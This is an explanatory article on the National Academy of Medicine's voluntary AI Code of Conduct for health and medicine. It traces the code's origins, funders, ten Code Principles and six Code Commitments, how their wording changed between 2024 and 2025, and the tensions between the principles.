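# The Code Principles and Code Commitments of the National Academy of Medicine's AI Code of Conduct

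## Where the code came from: earlier quality aims and a review of 60 documents, 2000–2024

The AI Code of Conduct of the National Academy of Medicine (NAM) is a voluntary code for artificial intelligence (AI) in health, health care and biomedical science. It has ten Code Principles, which name the values health AI should reflect, and six Code Commitments, which are short rules for people who make decisions about it. The NAM released a draft for public comment on 8 April 2024 and the final text in May 2025.

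The National Academy of Medicine advises the United States on health and medicine but does not regulate them. It is a private body under the 1863 charter of the National Academy of Sciences, and it began in 1970 as the Institute of Medicine and took its present name in 2015. It does not expect hospitals or software companies to adopt the code wholesale. The final text, *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025), offers the code as a touchstone that organizations writing their own AI rules can use to see what is missing.

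### Authors, funders and status

A steering committee oversaw the work. Its members came from health systems such as Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente, universities, patient advocacy and industry. The industry members included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Bakul Patel of Google, Roy Jakobs of Royal Philips and Wyatt Decker of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Adams, Fontaine and colleagues (2024) edited the draft, *Artificial Intelligence in Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science*. Two of the six editors were at the NAM, and the other four were at universities and research institutes in the United States and Hong Kong. The draft lists 19 committee members. By 2025 the committee had become an "author group" of 21, including Peter Lee of Microsoft and Kenneth Mandl of Harvard.

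The June 2024 conference slides *AI Code of Conduct for Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science* (Adams, Mandl and colleagues, 2024) name three co-chairs: the chief executives of Mayo Clinic and Philips, and Google's head of digital health strategy. They also list five funders in the order their money arrived. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation came first, followed by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and then the California Health Care Foundation. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, was fourth, and the National Institutes of Health was fifth. In its 2025 funding statement, the National Academy of Medicine thanked the other four but left out Epic without giving a reason. The editors of the draft declared no conflicts of interest, while everyone who worked on the final text had to file a statement of affiliations and financial interests. Firms whose products the code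 addresses helped write it and, in Epic's case, helped pay for the draft, though none of this shows that companies skewed the text in their favor.

The code also lacks the authority of a consensus report, which states a formal position of the academies. The draft appeared as a commentary, with a disclaimer that it was not a report of the NAM. The final text is a "Special Publication", which was peer reviewed but gives the views of its individual contributors. By publishing it, the NAM vouches for a careful process but does not endorse the conclusions. The code's list of principles does, however, go back to a consensus report from more than twenty years earlier.

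### From six aims to ten names

The ten Code Principles are engaged, safe, effective, equitable, efficient, accessible, transparent, accountable, secure and adaptive. Four come unchanged from *Crossing the Quality Chasm*, which the Institute of Medicine published in 2001 as the companion to *To Err Is Human* (2000), its report on medical error. The 2001 report's six aims were for health care to be safe, effective, patient-centered, timely, efficient and equitable.

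The six became ten through a different program, which began long before the current wave of AI. Michael McGinnis, Harvey Fineberg and Victor Dzau describe its origins in *Shared Commitments for Health and Health Care* (December 2024), a commentary for the National Academy of Medicine. They write that clinicians were failing to apply the evidence they had, and that researchers, relying on expensive studies done one after another, were not producing evidence fast enough for the new treatments coming into use. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine therefore brought together leaders from across the health sector, and the group's charter set out the idea of a Learning Health System.

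In a learning health system, a clinic records what happens to its patients, analysts evaluate the results, and the clinic changes its practice accordingly. It then uses the next round of records to check whether the change worked, so new knowledge becomes a by-product of ordinary care. This requires science, informatics, incentives and culture to be aligned. The NAM has since published more than 30 volumes on the subject, widening its focus from medical care to the health of whole populations and expanding its list of aims.

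The NAM now calls the items on the longer list its Shared Commitments, but in early 2024 it still called them the "core principles" of a Learning Health System. They apply to any part of the health system, with or without AI, and are distinct from the six Code Commitments. In its accounts of the change, the NAM does not match each old name to a new one, so two rows of the table are based on a comparison of definitions.

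| Aim of 2001 | Name among the ten | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Kept |
| Effective | Effective | Kept |
| Efficient | Efficient | Kept |
| Equitable | Equitable | Kept |
| Patient-centered | Engaged | Renamed (by comparison) |
| Timely | Accessible | Renamed and widened (by comparison) |
| None | Transparent | Added |
| None | Accountable | Added |
| None | Secure | Added |
| None | Adaptive | Added |

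The NAM has not counted the additions consistently. In April 2024 Adams and colleagues named three: transparency, accountability and security. That December, McGinnis, Fineberg and Dzau named five, adding accessibility and adaptability. The National Academy of Medicine's *Our Shared Commitments* (2025), a short brief, lists four, including adaptability but not accessibility. Four fits best, because the six original aims and four additions make the code's ten principles. On that count, "engaged" and "accessible" replace "patient-centered" and "timely". The brief's definitions support this, since "engaged" care puts people's own goals first and "accessible" care is timely, which was a separate aim in 2001, as well as convenient, interoperable and affordable. The National Academy of Medicine's *Learning Health System* page now has "fair" where the code has "equitable".

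### The review of 60 documents

By 2023, companies, governments and universities had all issued principles for responsible AI, among them the 23 Asilomar principles of 2017. Adams and colleagues complained that nobody had harmonized these efforts or compared them for overlap and completeness. They also thought many of the lists were too detailed to last. For example, a common requirement is that a system's results be explainable and reproducible, which is hard to apply to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. So before proposing a code, they carried out what they called a landscape review.

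The review took its starting criteria from *SHIFTing Artificial Intelligence to be Responsible in Healthcare* (Siala and Wang, 2022). For that paper, Siala and Wang searched PubMed and Google Scholar for articles from 2000 to 2020 on the ethics of AI in health. Their 96 search strings returned 57,535 results, most of them duplicates. They screened these down to 1,245 articles and then to 253, which they coded for recurring themes. They found five, whose initials spell SHIFT: sustainability, human-centeredness, inclusiveness, fairness and transparency. An article could fall under more than one theme. Transparency had 190 entries, followed by fairness (133), human-centeredness (58), sustainability (36) and inclusiveness (19).

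The NAM's editors then compared the five themes with 56 documents. These were research papers on responsible AI from 2018 to 2023, guidance from medical specialty societies to physicians who use AI, and frameworks and policies that the US federal government had issued up to May 2023, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. Fairness and transparency were well represented in the documents, but inclusiveness, sustainability and human-centeredness were not. Siala and Wang's counts ranked the themes in much the same way. The two reviews drew on largely different documents, so their agreement makes the finding more believable.

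According to the editors, the comparison also showed that the five themes left out, or treated too lightly, four matters that a code for health AI needs: accountability, data protection, ongoing assessment and safety. None of the four is a heading, but Siala and Wang did cover much of this material. They put privacy, confidentiality and consent to the use of data under transparency, where these topics make up 128 of the 190 entries. Under fairness they discussed programs that would routinely re-evaluate algorithms already in use. Accountability, which in their definition includes safety, was one of the six ethical characteristics they started from. Still, a hospital manager would be unlikely to look for much of this under the labels they used, which is a fair reason to want different headings in a code that people are supposed to consult in a hurry.

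Because global companies build much of the AI that American hospitals use, the editors added four international documents, from the World Health Organization, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, bringing the total to 60. The international principles agreed with the ten Code Principles but also covered environmental protection or efficiency, which the editors had not found in the 56 US-focused documents.

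From the whole set they drew three gaps that a code should fill.

Many documents called for unbiased AI, but few linked how far a system's results discriminate to who takes part in designing it, a connection the editors thought mattered. Patients, clinicians, developers and regulators each know things the others do not, such as whether a tool solves the right problem or fits into a working day. The editors wanted inclusive collaboration among these groups, from choosing the problem to monitoring the system after launch.

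*Ongoing safety assessment.* A conventional medical device stays as it was when the regulator approved it. Some AI tools keep learning, so a tool that passed its tests in one hospital may behave differently in another, or in the same hospital a year later. Even a fixed model can lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change, a problem known as model drift. The editors acknowledged that the federal government was actively working on rules, but saw much less attention to a "safety culture", the shared habits and attitudes that lead an organization to look for trouble before a rule requires it.

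*Efficiency or environmental protection.* Data centers use electricity and water, and their hardware uses scarce minerals. The editors cited a 2018 projection that information and communication technology would account for more than 14% of global emissions by 2040. Because that figure covers the entire sector, readers can learn little from it about emissions from AI, and even less about those from AI in hospitals.

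The editors made two statements about the environment that are hard to reconcile. They wrote that the international documents include environmental protection, and two pages later that none of the 60 publications "substantively addressed" the environmental implications of developing AI. Both can be true if the four international documents name the environment as a value but barely discuss it. The word "substantively" suggests that the editors meant this, but they did not say so or explain what counted as substantive. Siala and Wang's standard was of little help here because they used "sustainable" AI mostly to mean local leadership and social sustainability.

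Other parts of the review are just as hard to check. The editors didn't report how many documents covered each theme, and their reference list has only 38 entries, so readers cannot recheck all 60 documents. The editors' categories also changed. In the June slides, Adams and colleagues listed accountability, data protection and safety as "inconsistencies", and counted four gaps instead of three, with human-centricity as the addition. The broad result still holds that fairness and transparency appear throughout the documents while coverage of other concerns is uneven. But the exact list of gaps looks more like the editors' judgment than something they measured.

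### How far the review produced the principles

The ten Code Principles have the same names as the ten Shared Commitments, and a study of 60 documents on AI is very unlikely to have arrived at those names independently. The dates make it even less likely. A bookmark from the National Academy of Medicine (2024), with 14 March 2024 in its file name, less than four weeks before the draft, already lists all ten as features of a Learning Health System, each with a one-line definition. LIMSWiki's *Learning health systems*, an online reference page, dates the list to 2023, but that claim is tagged "citation needed".

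In the draft, Adams and colleagues gave the Code Principles two origins in one sentence, writing that the review "identified" them and that they were "based on the core LHS principles". Later descriptions are clearer. One of the June slides, just after the findings of the review, refers to an "overlay" of the Learning Health System (LHS) principles. In the final text, the National Academy of Medicine called the Shared Commitments the foundation of the Code Principles and, in a table, gave the two lists one joint label. It described the project's aim as harmonizing existing principles, filling gaps and mapping the result to the Shared Commitments, which must therefore have already existed.

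The principles' names were inherited, but there is good evidence that the review changed their content. The March bookmark defined "efficient" as getting the best outcomes from the resources available and did not mention the environment. The April draft also required an efficient AI system to reduce its harm to the natural environment, or at least not add to it, and the editors tied that change directly to the omission they had found. Revisions to two other principles began to address the remaining gaps. "Safe" now included continuous vigilance, and "accessible" included involving stakeholders throughout a system's life.

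Building on the six aims is practical because hospitals have used them for two decades, and a quality department that already reports on safety, effectiveness and equity can take on AI without learning a second vocabulary. The drawback is that some new concerns do not get their own headings. Environmental harm shares one with cost, and human-centeredness, one of the themes that the review found thinly covered, falls only partly under "engaged". Words as broad as "safe" and "effective" can also cover almost any worry about AI. The editors report that the international documents agreed with the Code Principles, but almost any document probably would have, so the agreement is weak evidence that these are the right ten.

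The draft code was based on the earlier version of the Shared Commitments. In its 2025 account of the project, the National Academy of Medicine cites the paper by McGinnis, Fineberg and Dzau for the commitments, but that paper came out eight months after the draft code. The NAM revised the definitions in between. In March 2024, for example, "secure" referred to safeguards on "digital or analog tools", and by December to safeguards on data and "digital/AI tools". Work on the code may have influenced this change, though the NAM has not said so. Fineberg was also president of the Moore Foundation, the code's first funder.

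The steering committee developed the six Code Commitments through discussion rather than from an existing list. But the theory it relied on, that a few simple rules can steer a complex system, goes back to an appendix of *Crossing the Quality Chasm*.

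## The ten Code Principles and how their wording changed, 2024–2025

Each Code Principle is one word followed by a definition of no more than 35 words. None of the definitions specifies who must act. "Effective", for example, requires an application "proven to achieve the intended improvement", which leaves open who supplies the proof. Elsewhere in the 2025 publication, the National Academy of Medicine advises developers, researchers, health systems, insurers, patients and federal agencies on their roles, but arranges that advice under the six Code Commitments, so linking it to particular principles, as this section does, takes some interpretation.

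The table paraphrases the National Academy of Medicine's final wording beside the Shared Commitments of the same names. The wording of the Shared Commitments comes from *NAM Paper Presents Shared Commitments to Increase Performance and Trust*, the Academy's announcement of the December 2024 paper. Seven of the code's definitions date from April 2024, earlier than the Shared Commitments, so a difference between the columns does not necessarily mean that the code's editors changed an older text.

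| Name | As a Shared Commitment | As a Code Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Put people's goals first and act on them | Understand, express and prioritize people's needs, preferences and goals throughout the AI lifecycle |
| Accessible | Provide timely, convenient, interoperable and affordable services | Give stakeholders access to, and a part in, every stage of the AI lifecycle and its governance |
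| Effective | Apply up-to-date evidence to reach goals | Prove that the application brings the intended improvement, within established ethical principles |
| Equitable | Advance equal opportunity to reach full health | Prove appropriate steps toward fair development and fair access to AI's benefits and protections |
| Secure | Build safeguards into the use of data and digital or AI tools | Validate privacy and security procedures, with health data as a protected utility for the common good |
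| Safe | Use verified protocols against unintended harm | Keep watching for, and controlling, possible harm to individuals and groups |
| Transparent | Be fully clear about activities, processes, results and reports | Provide open, understandable information on a system's components, performance and outcomes |
| Accountable | Set clear responsibilities, useful measures and reliable feedback | Take identifiable, measurable actions, document benefits, and have controls and accountability for harm |
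| Adaptive | Make continuous learning central to an organization's practices | Keep information on results flowing, for learning and improvement |
| Efficient | Get the best outcomes and affordability from available resources | Use fewer resources for better health, without environmental harm |

### Participation: engaged and accessible

"Engaged" is about whose goals shape an AI system, and it closely follows the Shared Commitment. The National Academy of Medicine connects it with agency, people's ability to make informed choices and act on their own goals and values. The duty falls first on developers, who decide what problem a tool should solve, and then on the hospitals that fit the tool into care. A developer could show that it met the principle by recording what patients and clinicians wanted and how the design changed as a result. The Academy also gives the example of a rural hospital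 that treats many migrant farmworkers, where staff would adapt an AI application to patients' languages and to the need to contact them again later.

The meaning of "Accessible" changes much more. As a Shared Commitment, it describes care that patients can get soon and afford, but in the code it means that stakeholders can take part in designing, building, running and governing AI. A hospital with cheap same-day appointments would still fail to meet the code's definition if no patient or nurse had any part in choosing or monitoring its AI. It might meet the definition by giving patients seats on the committee that approves AI tools and training them well enough to participate. The definition also requires access to be "seamless", which has no obvious measure.

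Some of the older meaning now falls under other principles. Access to the benefits of AI is part of "equitable", and cost is part of "efficient". But timeliness, convenience and interoperability (the ability of different computer systems to exchange data) appear in none of the ten definitions. The National Academy of Medicine treats interoperability as a task for the design stage. Readers who know the Shared Commitments could easily misread the code on these points.

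The two participation principles, "engaged" and "accessible", also overlap, though a company can satisfy one without the other. A company that surveys patients carefully and builds what they ask for has largely met "engaged", but it has not met "accessible" if those patients have no say when it later changes the product.

### Proof: effective, equitable and secure

The Shared Commitments refer to evidence that clinicians apply, whereas the code requires proof of the AI application's own effect on people's health or the "human condition". Accuracy alone does not establish this. A model might correctly predict an infection but help nobody because its warning arrives after the doctor has started treatment.

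AI models can also be inaccurate. The National Academy of Medicine cites a 2021 study in which Wong and colleagues tested a model that came with a widely used electronic health record and predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In practice, the model missed some cases and raised too many alerts.

The National Academy of Medicine's account of the AI lifecycle indicates what proof would involve:

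- Developers compare the system's output with expert clinical judgment. They measure its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags), its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly leaves alone) and its predictive value (how often its results are right).
- The hospital runs the system in a test environment on real-world data, because a model that works in one place may have learned patterns peculiar to that place.
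- After the system goes live, staff assess it again against clinical and economic goals that they set at the design stage.

Even with these steps, "proven" has no agreed threshold. In 2025 the National Academy of Medicine reported that the United States had no national standards for assessing health AI models. A vendor and a hospital could therefore disagree about whether a tool works and both cite the code.

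The "Equitable" principle also requires proof, but only that a developer took "appropriate steps" toward fairness. This is easier than showing that the results are fair. These steps could include using representative data, checking performance in different groups and involving patients and ethics specialists in the design.

A well-known failure shows why the choice of steps matters. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), cited by the National Academy of Medicine, examined a model that selected patients for extra help. The model used past health care costs as a stand-in for illness, and it selected Black patients at half the rate of White patients who were less sick. Checking that the data included enough Black patients would not have exposed the problem, because the fault was in what the model predicted.

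"Equitable" also means access to AI's benefits and to measures that reduce its risks. Developers can provide only part of this. A small rural hospital may be unable to pay for a good tool or for the staff to check it, so the National Academy of Medicine proposes incentives and support for low-resourced organizations, like those that helped hospitals adopt electronic health records. The Shared Commitment is broader, since people with equal access to fair AI can still have very unequal chances of good health.

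"Secure" requires "validated procedures" for privacy and security. In practice these would include encryption, strict limits on who can see data, and compliance with federal privacy law. The National Academy of Medicine also describes an option for outside validation, a certification program from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The program checks how an organization removes identifying details, limits the use of data and informs patients.

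The definition also includes a claim absent from the Shared Commitment, that sources of health data should be a "fully protected core utility" serving the common good, which includes continuous learning with AI. The word "utility" suggests a shared resource that nobody should contaminate, like a water supply. An organization could have excellent security without agreeing with this view of what health data are for.

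The definition also does not specify who would run the utility, who could draw on it or whether patients could refuse. In surveys and interviews that the National Academy of Medicine cites, most patients were willing to share data to improve health but also wanted control over it, and they were less interested in uses aimed at profit.

### Results: safe, transparent, accountable and adaptive

The Shared Commitment to safety relies on "verified protocols", which an organization can write in advance. The code puts more weight on what happens once a tool is in use, when model drift can occur. It also covers harm to "population groups", since a tool can look safe on average while failing a minority. The National Academy of Medicine advises developers to build ways to monitor their products and report problems. It then advises health systems to track local performance, adjust the tool and retire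 it if necessary, and suggests that hospitals consider special units to manage AI quality.

"Transparent" first described an organization's conduct but now describes the AI system. Information must be understandable as well as open, so a technical file that only engineers can read would not be enough.

"Accountable" requires actions that people can identify and measure, a record of benefits, and someone to answer for harm. The Shared Commitment calls for "clear responsibilities", a phrase missing from the code's definition, but the rest of the publication doesn't divide responsibility clearly. The National Academy of Medicine holds clinicians ultimately accountable for the treatments they give, and warns in its workforce advice that they may be personally liable for errors involving AI. It suggests that buyers could use contracts to shift liability for faulty output to developers, while the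 buyer or clinician stays liable for misuse. A hospital that wanted to meet the principle would have to settle these matters in writing before using a tool.

The code defines "adaptive" in terms of reporting, requiring the "accountability framework" to keep delivering information on the results of AI so that people can learn from it. Software that never changes can meet this requirement if the hospital keeps collecting and sharing its results, and constant retraining is no substitute for that reporting.

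The National Academy of Medicine does not keep to its own definition of "adaptive." In a discussion of ethics, it applies the word to IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from images, because the program gained its abilities from training data. This use describes the tool and is unrelated to reporting. It also obscures the fact that a program can learn from data before release without continuing to learn afterward.

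### Efficient, and what changed after the draft

"Efficient" is the only principle about the use of resources, and the only one whose definition changed substantially after the 2024 draft. The NAM added the word "controls" to two other definitions. The remaining seven stayed the same, apart from the spelling of "lifecycle".

| Principle | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "continuous vigilance" for potentially harmful consequences | "continuous vigilance and controls" for them |
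| Accountable | "clear accountability" for potentially adverse consequences | "clear controls and accountability" for them |
| Efficient | "reduced costs for health gained", with environmental harm reduced or at least neutral | "reductions in resources to achieve improved health outcomes", without accompanying environmental harm |

Adams and colleagues had described efficiency as a ratio of cost to health. If a clinic spends $1 million a year and its patients gain 100 healthy years of life, each healthy year costs $10,000. If the clinic spends $1.2 million with an AI tool and its patients gain 150 healthy years, each costs $8,000. The tool is efficient under the draft but may not be under the final text, because the clinic uses more resources than before.

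Now suppose a different tool cuts spending to $800,000 and leaves the gain at 100 years. The cost is again $8,000 a year, so this tool also passes the draft's test, but the final wording seems to require better health, and health has not improved. "Reductions in resources to achieve improved health outcomes" could be read more generously to mean that each improvement should take fewer resources, which would bring back something close to the old ratio. The wording allows both readings, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the first tool would need to know which one applies.

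"Resources" is also broader than "costs", since it can include staff time, electricity and water. Under the draft, a tool was acceptable if it did not make environmental harm worse. Read literally, the final text allows no adverse impact, a standard that any tool running in a data center would struggle to meet. The final text also drops the draft's preference for reducing environmental harm. Neither version gives a baseline or a method of measurement. A developer's most practical response may be to consider adapting an existing model before building a new one, a tradeoff that the National Academy of Medicine (NAM) raises. The NAM did not use the new wording throughout the publication, and its discussion of ethics still refers to "reducing costs for health gained".

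The two additions of "controls" are small but useful, because a control prevents or limits harm, while vigilance means looking for it. A control could be a rule about which patients a tool may assess, or a level of error at which staff must turn it off. The National Academy of Medicine warns against depending on clinicians to double-check AI output, because they are unlikely to catch errors consistently as the number of tools grows. A hospital should therefore judge a tool's error rate without assuming that a doctor will correct the mistakes.

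The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) described its revisions as edits "for clarity and emphasis" and did not explain them individually. An organization that had based its rules on the draft would need to add ways to limit harm and reconsider its test of efficiency. The revisions add no deadlines or numerical limits and do not divide responsibility more clearly. The NAM did not change "accessible", "adaptive" or the claim about data in "secure", which are the parts of the code that differ most from the Shared Commitments.

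### Why explainability and reproducibility are missing

An explainable system is one whose users can understand how it reached a result, and a reproducible system gives the same result for the same input. Adams and colleagues thought explainability and reproducibility were hard to apply to large language models and did not include either as a principle in the draft. The NAM did not add them in 2025.

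The code requires transparency, which the National Academy of Medicine distinguishes from explainability. The Academy describes transparency as sharing information about data sources, methods and test results with the people affected. Many modern models are "black boxes", meaning even their developers struggle to understand how they reach a particular answer. But a company can still disclose where the training data came from, how often the model is wrong and for which patients it works badly.

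One practical form is a model label, a one-page summary for clinicians that the National Academy of Medicine compares to a template for transparency. It describes the model, its outputs and performance, its data sources, directions for use and warnings. A doctor could see from the label that a model had never been tested on children and decide not to use it for a child. The label would not show why the model had flagged one adult and not another.

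There is a good case for leaving explainability out, because a principle that many current tools could not meet would either exclude those tools or lead people to ignore the code. Performance can also matter more to a patient than an explanation, and the two sometimes conflict. The National Academy of Medicine notes that rule-based systems, which use factors clinicians recognize, are easier to interpret, but that this choice of factors can limit their performance.

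The case for including explainability is that clinicians have to decide whether to follow a recommendation for the patient in front of them, and a model's average error rate only partly helps with that. The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) calls understanding the rationale for AI guidance "crucial for clinical decision making". It asks developers to promote explainability "where possible" and advises researchers that algorithms "should strive for explainability". These passages amount to a qualified requirement, which the NAM could have written into the principles.

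According to the National Academy of Medicine, generative systems may give inconsistent results from the same input, but models that classify or predict, such as those that read scans, give consistent ones. The inconsistency of language models is therefore a weak reason to omit reproducibility for every kind of health AI. The Academy does call for "reproducible" and "interpretable" performance measures, but this is a different requirement, because a test of a chatbot can be repeatable even if the chatbot's answers vary. For example, evaluators can ask the same questions many times and report the range of scores.

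### Conflicts between principles

The National Academy of Medicine accepts that its principles can conflict and names four cases: "safe" and "effective" against "transparent", "adaptive" against "accountable", "equitable" against "secure", and "engaged" against "efficient".

The conflict between equity and security is the best supported by evidence. If patients must opt in before developers can use their records, they have more control over their data, but fewer take part. A 2023 meta-analysis by de Man and colleagues, which the NAM cites, found average consent rates of 84% under opt-in and 96.8% under opt-out. Where researchers explained both procedures, the rates were 21% and 95.6%. The people who opted in were also more likely to be male, better educated and better paid, so a model trained on their records may work less well for everyone else. Records from patients in small groups are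 also harder to make anonymous, so including them raises the risk to those patients' privacy, while leaving them out makes the model less fair.

The argument that openness can reduce safety is weaker. The NAM writes that opening the black box may make a tool less safe or effective, but its first reason is that people may rely on AI without being able to assess the underlying information. That is a danger of closed systems, so it supports openness. A better argument would be that simpler, more interpretable models can perform worse.

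The NAM's practical example is more convincing. AI that drafts clinical notes can save doctors time and catch errors in medication lists, but patients may not understand what they are agreeing to. If the tool makes care safer, patients who refuse it may receive worse care, and people from marginalized groups may be more likely to refuse.

The definitions also create two conflicts beyond the four. "Transparent" requires information about a system's components, which can include training data that "secure" requires to be kept private. Developers can usually publish summaries instead of records, but a summary of a handful of patients with a rare disease may still identify someone.

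Proving that a tool works also costs money. The National Academy of Medicine reports that adding a complex predictive model to an existing system can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars over time, and that the full cost includes monitoring, staff and compliance. Each extra test strengthens the case that a tool is effective but uses resources that the "efficient" principle is meant to save. Large academic hospitals can afford this more easily than rural clinics, so strict standards of proof may widen the gap in access that the "equitable" principle is meant to close.

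The code gives no order of priority for such cases. In the example of software that diagnoses eye disease, the National Academy of Medicine favors accountability over adaptability, partly because accountability prompts people to check whether errors fall mostly on certain groups. For a tool in a life-threatening situation, it accepts that adaptability may matter more, provided that rules for changing the software are already in place. It leaves the choice to the people affected, with the Code Commitments to guide the process, and recommends that local governance bodies set up open procedures for managing conflicts and deciding priorities. This flexibility suits a code for organizations as different as software companies and rural clinics, but it also means that two hospitals could settle the same conflict in opposite ways and both be following the code.

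## The six Code Commitments and how they are meant to guide decisions, 2024–2025

The six Code Commitments are supposed to help with decisions that the Code Principles do not settle, such as whether a hospital manager should buy a health AI tool or switch it off. In its discussion of ethics, the National Academy of Medicine (NAM) calls the principles "substantive", because they describe what AI should be like, and the commitments "procedural", because they guide how people develop AI and settle conflicts between principles.

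The division between principles and commitments is not clean. "Ensure equity" requires a fair result rather than a procedure, and it overlaps with the principle "equitable". The project's web page, *Health Care Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct*, also calls the commitments "core values", although the 2025 publication uses "values" for the principles.

### Why a few simple rules

The case for a short second list comes from complex adaptive systems theory, which the consultant Paul Plsek introduced to the Institute of Medicine's readers in an appendix to *Crossing the Quality Chasm*. *Redesigning Health Care with Insights from the Science of Complex Adaptive Systems* (Plsek, 2001) defines such a system as a collection of agents who are free to act unpredictably and whose actions change one another's circumstances. American health care fits this description. For instance, if hospitals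 use AI to write fuller bills, insurers may respond by using AI to look for reasons to refuse them, an outcome nobody planned.

An engineer can specify every part of a machine, but people don't always behave as planners expect. Plsek writes that planners usually respond by adding more detailed rules, and that this is a mistake. A few rules that everyone applies locally can produce complicated and useful behavior without a central controller. In a 1987 model by Reynolds, each animal avoids collisions, matches its neighbors' speed and moves toward the middle of the group, and a flock forms with no leader. Plsek's business example is Visa, whose member banks agree on card numbering, card appearance and electronic interfaces and compete on everything else.

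Plsek recommends simple rules for problems where people only moderately agree on the goal and are only moderately certain what works. Where people agree on the goal and know what works, as in routine gallbladder surgery, detailed instructions are better. Many decisions about health AI are of the first kind, but some, such as how to encrypt patient records, probably are not.

The committee behind the Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) used work on complex adaptive systems as a framework for its new rules for health care. *The Simple Health System Rules That Create Value*, a later article on Plsek's appendix, lists ten of these rules, including "The patient is the source of control" and "Transparency is necessary". Adams and colleagues applied the theory to AI in the 2024 draft, arguing that small local changes can spread through feedback and alter the whole system.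 For example, if several hospitals refuse to buy AI without seeing test results, vendors may start preparing results for every customer, and other hospitals may come to expect them.

Neither the draft nor the final text offers evidence that this works for AI. Both rely on the 2001 report, and Plsek's examples come mostly from nature, computing and business, with a brief mention of early work in health care. The comparison with Visa is also weaker than it looks, because Visa's rules are exact enough for a bank to tell easily whether it is following them. Two hospitals could sincerely believe that they were ensuring equity while doing opposite things, and neither has to follow the code. Plsek warned that simple rules can never give the assurance possible with a machine, and advised starting with a "good enough plan", watching the results and adjusting. The theory therefore supports trying a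 short list and checking the results, but it gives little reason to expect success.

Plsek also divided simple rules into directions, prohibitions, and grants of resources or permission, and suggested that a good set might contain all three. All six commitments are directions, and none forbids a practice such as using an untested tool on patients.

### What changed after the draft

The table compares the draft by Adams and colleagues with the final text from the National Academy of Medicine.

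| Draft label | Final label | Final rule, in paraphrase | Change to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Advance humanity | Make human health and connection the main aims | "Human connection" became "connection" |
| Benefits | Ensure equity | Distribute benefits and risks fairly | None |
| Involvement | Engage impacted individuals | Treat people as partners with agency at every stage | Spelling only |
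| Workforce well-being | Improve workforce well-being | Renew health workers' moral well-being and shared purpose | Grammar only |
| Monitoring | Monitor performance | Track AI's effects on health and safety, and share methods and evidence openly and clearly | None |
| Innovation | Innovate and learn | Innovate with scalable design, adopt, learn together, improve and raise the standard of practice | "With scalable design" added; "clinical practice" became "practice" |

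The new labels are instructions, which suits rules for making decisions. They are also more accurate, since "benefits" was a poor name for a rule that also covers risks. The final text still uses one old label, "involvement", in its discussion of ethics.

Shortening "human connection" probably doesn't change the meaning, because "human" still applies to both nouns and the NAM uses the full phrase elsewhere. Removing "clinical" matters more because it extends the rule to work such as public health, research and administration, where there may be no clinician treating a patient.

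### Advance humanity

This commitment protects human agency and human connection. The National Academy of Medicine applies agency, the idea behind the principle "engaged", to people's control over their personal data in AI models and over the decisions AI makes. Patients can exercise that control only if they understand a recommendation, its risks and its uncertainty. Human connection is the relationship between patients and the people who care for them. Patients' trust depends on this relationship, and doctors find much of the meaning of their work in it.

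Automation can help or harm these relationships. Using software for billing codes may give the doctor more time to talk, but using it to take a patient's sensitive medical history removes a conversation.

The NAM concludes that AI "may best be designed" to support human decisions until there is adequate evidence that it equals or exceeds human judgment in a particular use and can keep doing so safely and fairly. The test applies to each use separately, so good results on eye photographs would not justify letting a program diagnose chest X-rays on its own. The publication does not specify how much evidence is adequate.

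The NAM compares AI to an aviation copilot but also notes that people can rely too heavily on AI's recommendations. Keeping a person in charge is therefore not enough to make a tool safe. A developer would need to test both how well the tool performs alone and how well doctors make decisions with it.

Under the National Academy of Medicine's guidance, one duty of developers is to let users and patients see which AI is operating, how it works and whether it is appropriate for the patient. The priority actions are to develop standards for judging whether AI serves society's goals and to create incentives for independent evaluation and certification.

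### Ensure equity

The rule covers risks as well as benefits. A hospital that tested unproven tools only in its clinic for uninsured patients would violate it, even if everyone benefited later.

The National Academy of Medicine advises health systems to require equity impact assessments, which look for differences in access and outcomes between groups, and to have the results reported openly. It also warns that if some patients received worse care in the past, AI in a Learning Health System can learn from their records and repeat or widen the difference, which will then appear in the next set of records.

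The National Academy of Medicine's list includes two priority actions. The first is a standard set of measures for bias in data, in AI output and in how people use it. Without a standard set, each vendor can choose whichever measure makes its product look fair. The second is financial and practical support for organizations with few resources.

### Engage impacted individuals

A partner "with agency" can influence a decision, so surveying partners after a purchase would not be enough. Patients have had less influence than clinicians. The National Academy of Medicine cites a systematic review of diagnostic AI studies in which patients' perspectives were half as likely to appear as clinicians'. The review covered only studies in English and leaned toward rich countries.

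Health systems should ask patients how, why and when they want AI used on their behalf. Developers should be especially attentive when the user and the person affected are different people. For example, a doctor may want fewer alerts, while the patient wants the tool to miss nothing.

The NAM also suggests that patient advocates could press for a public directory of each hospital's AI tools, a right to opt out, and representatives with a legally enforceable duty of loyalty to patients. These suggestions go well beyond the commitment's priority actions, which are to encourage participation, set up local governance bodies and educate the people affected.

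Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, object that the code refers broadly to "clinicians" and "workforce" without giving nurses a distinct role. Nurses are the largest group of health workers and enter much of the data that AI uses. Hospitals could address this by giving nurses seats on their AI committees and, as Cary and colleagues recommend, protected time to attend.

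### Improve workforce well-being

This commitment adds a concern for health workers, whom none of the ten principles mentions. The National Academy of Medicine gives the earlier example of electronic health records, which studies have linked to fewer adverse events but also to lower job satisfaction and more burnout.

AI could repeat that experience. Software that clears the normal chest X-rays would leave radiologists with only difficult cases all day. Managers who want to recover the cost of a tool could also fill the time it saves with extra duties.

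A hospital would meet the commitment by involving its staff in choosing AI and training them in the AI's limits. It could also schedule "AI Timeouts", when staff must stop and review the output. The National Academy of Medicine's priority actions are better working and learning environments, research, retraining, and help adapting to disruptive technology.

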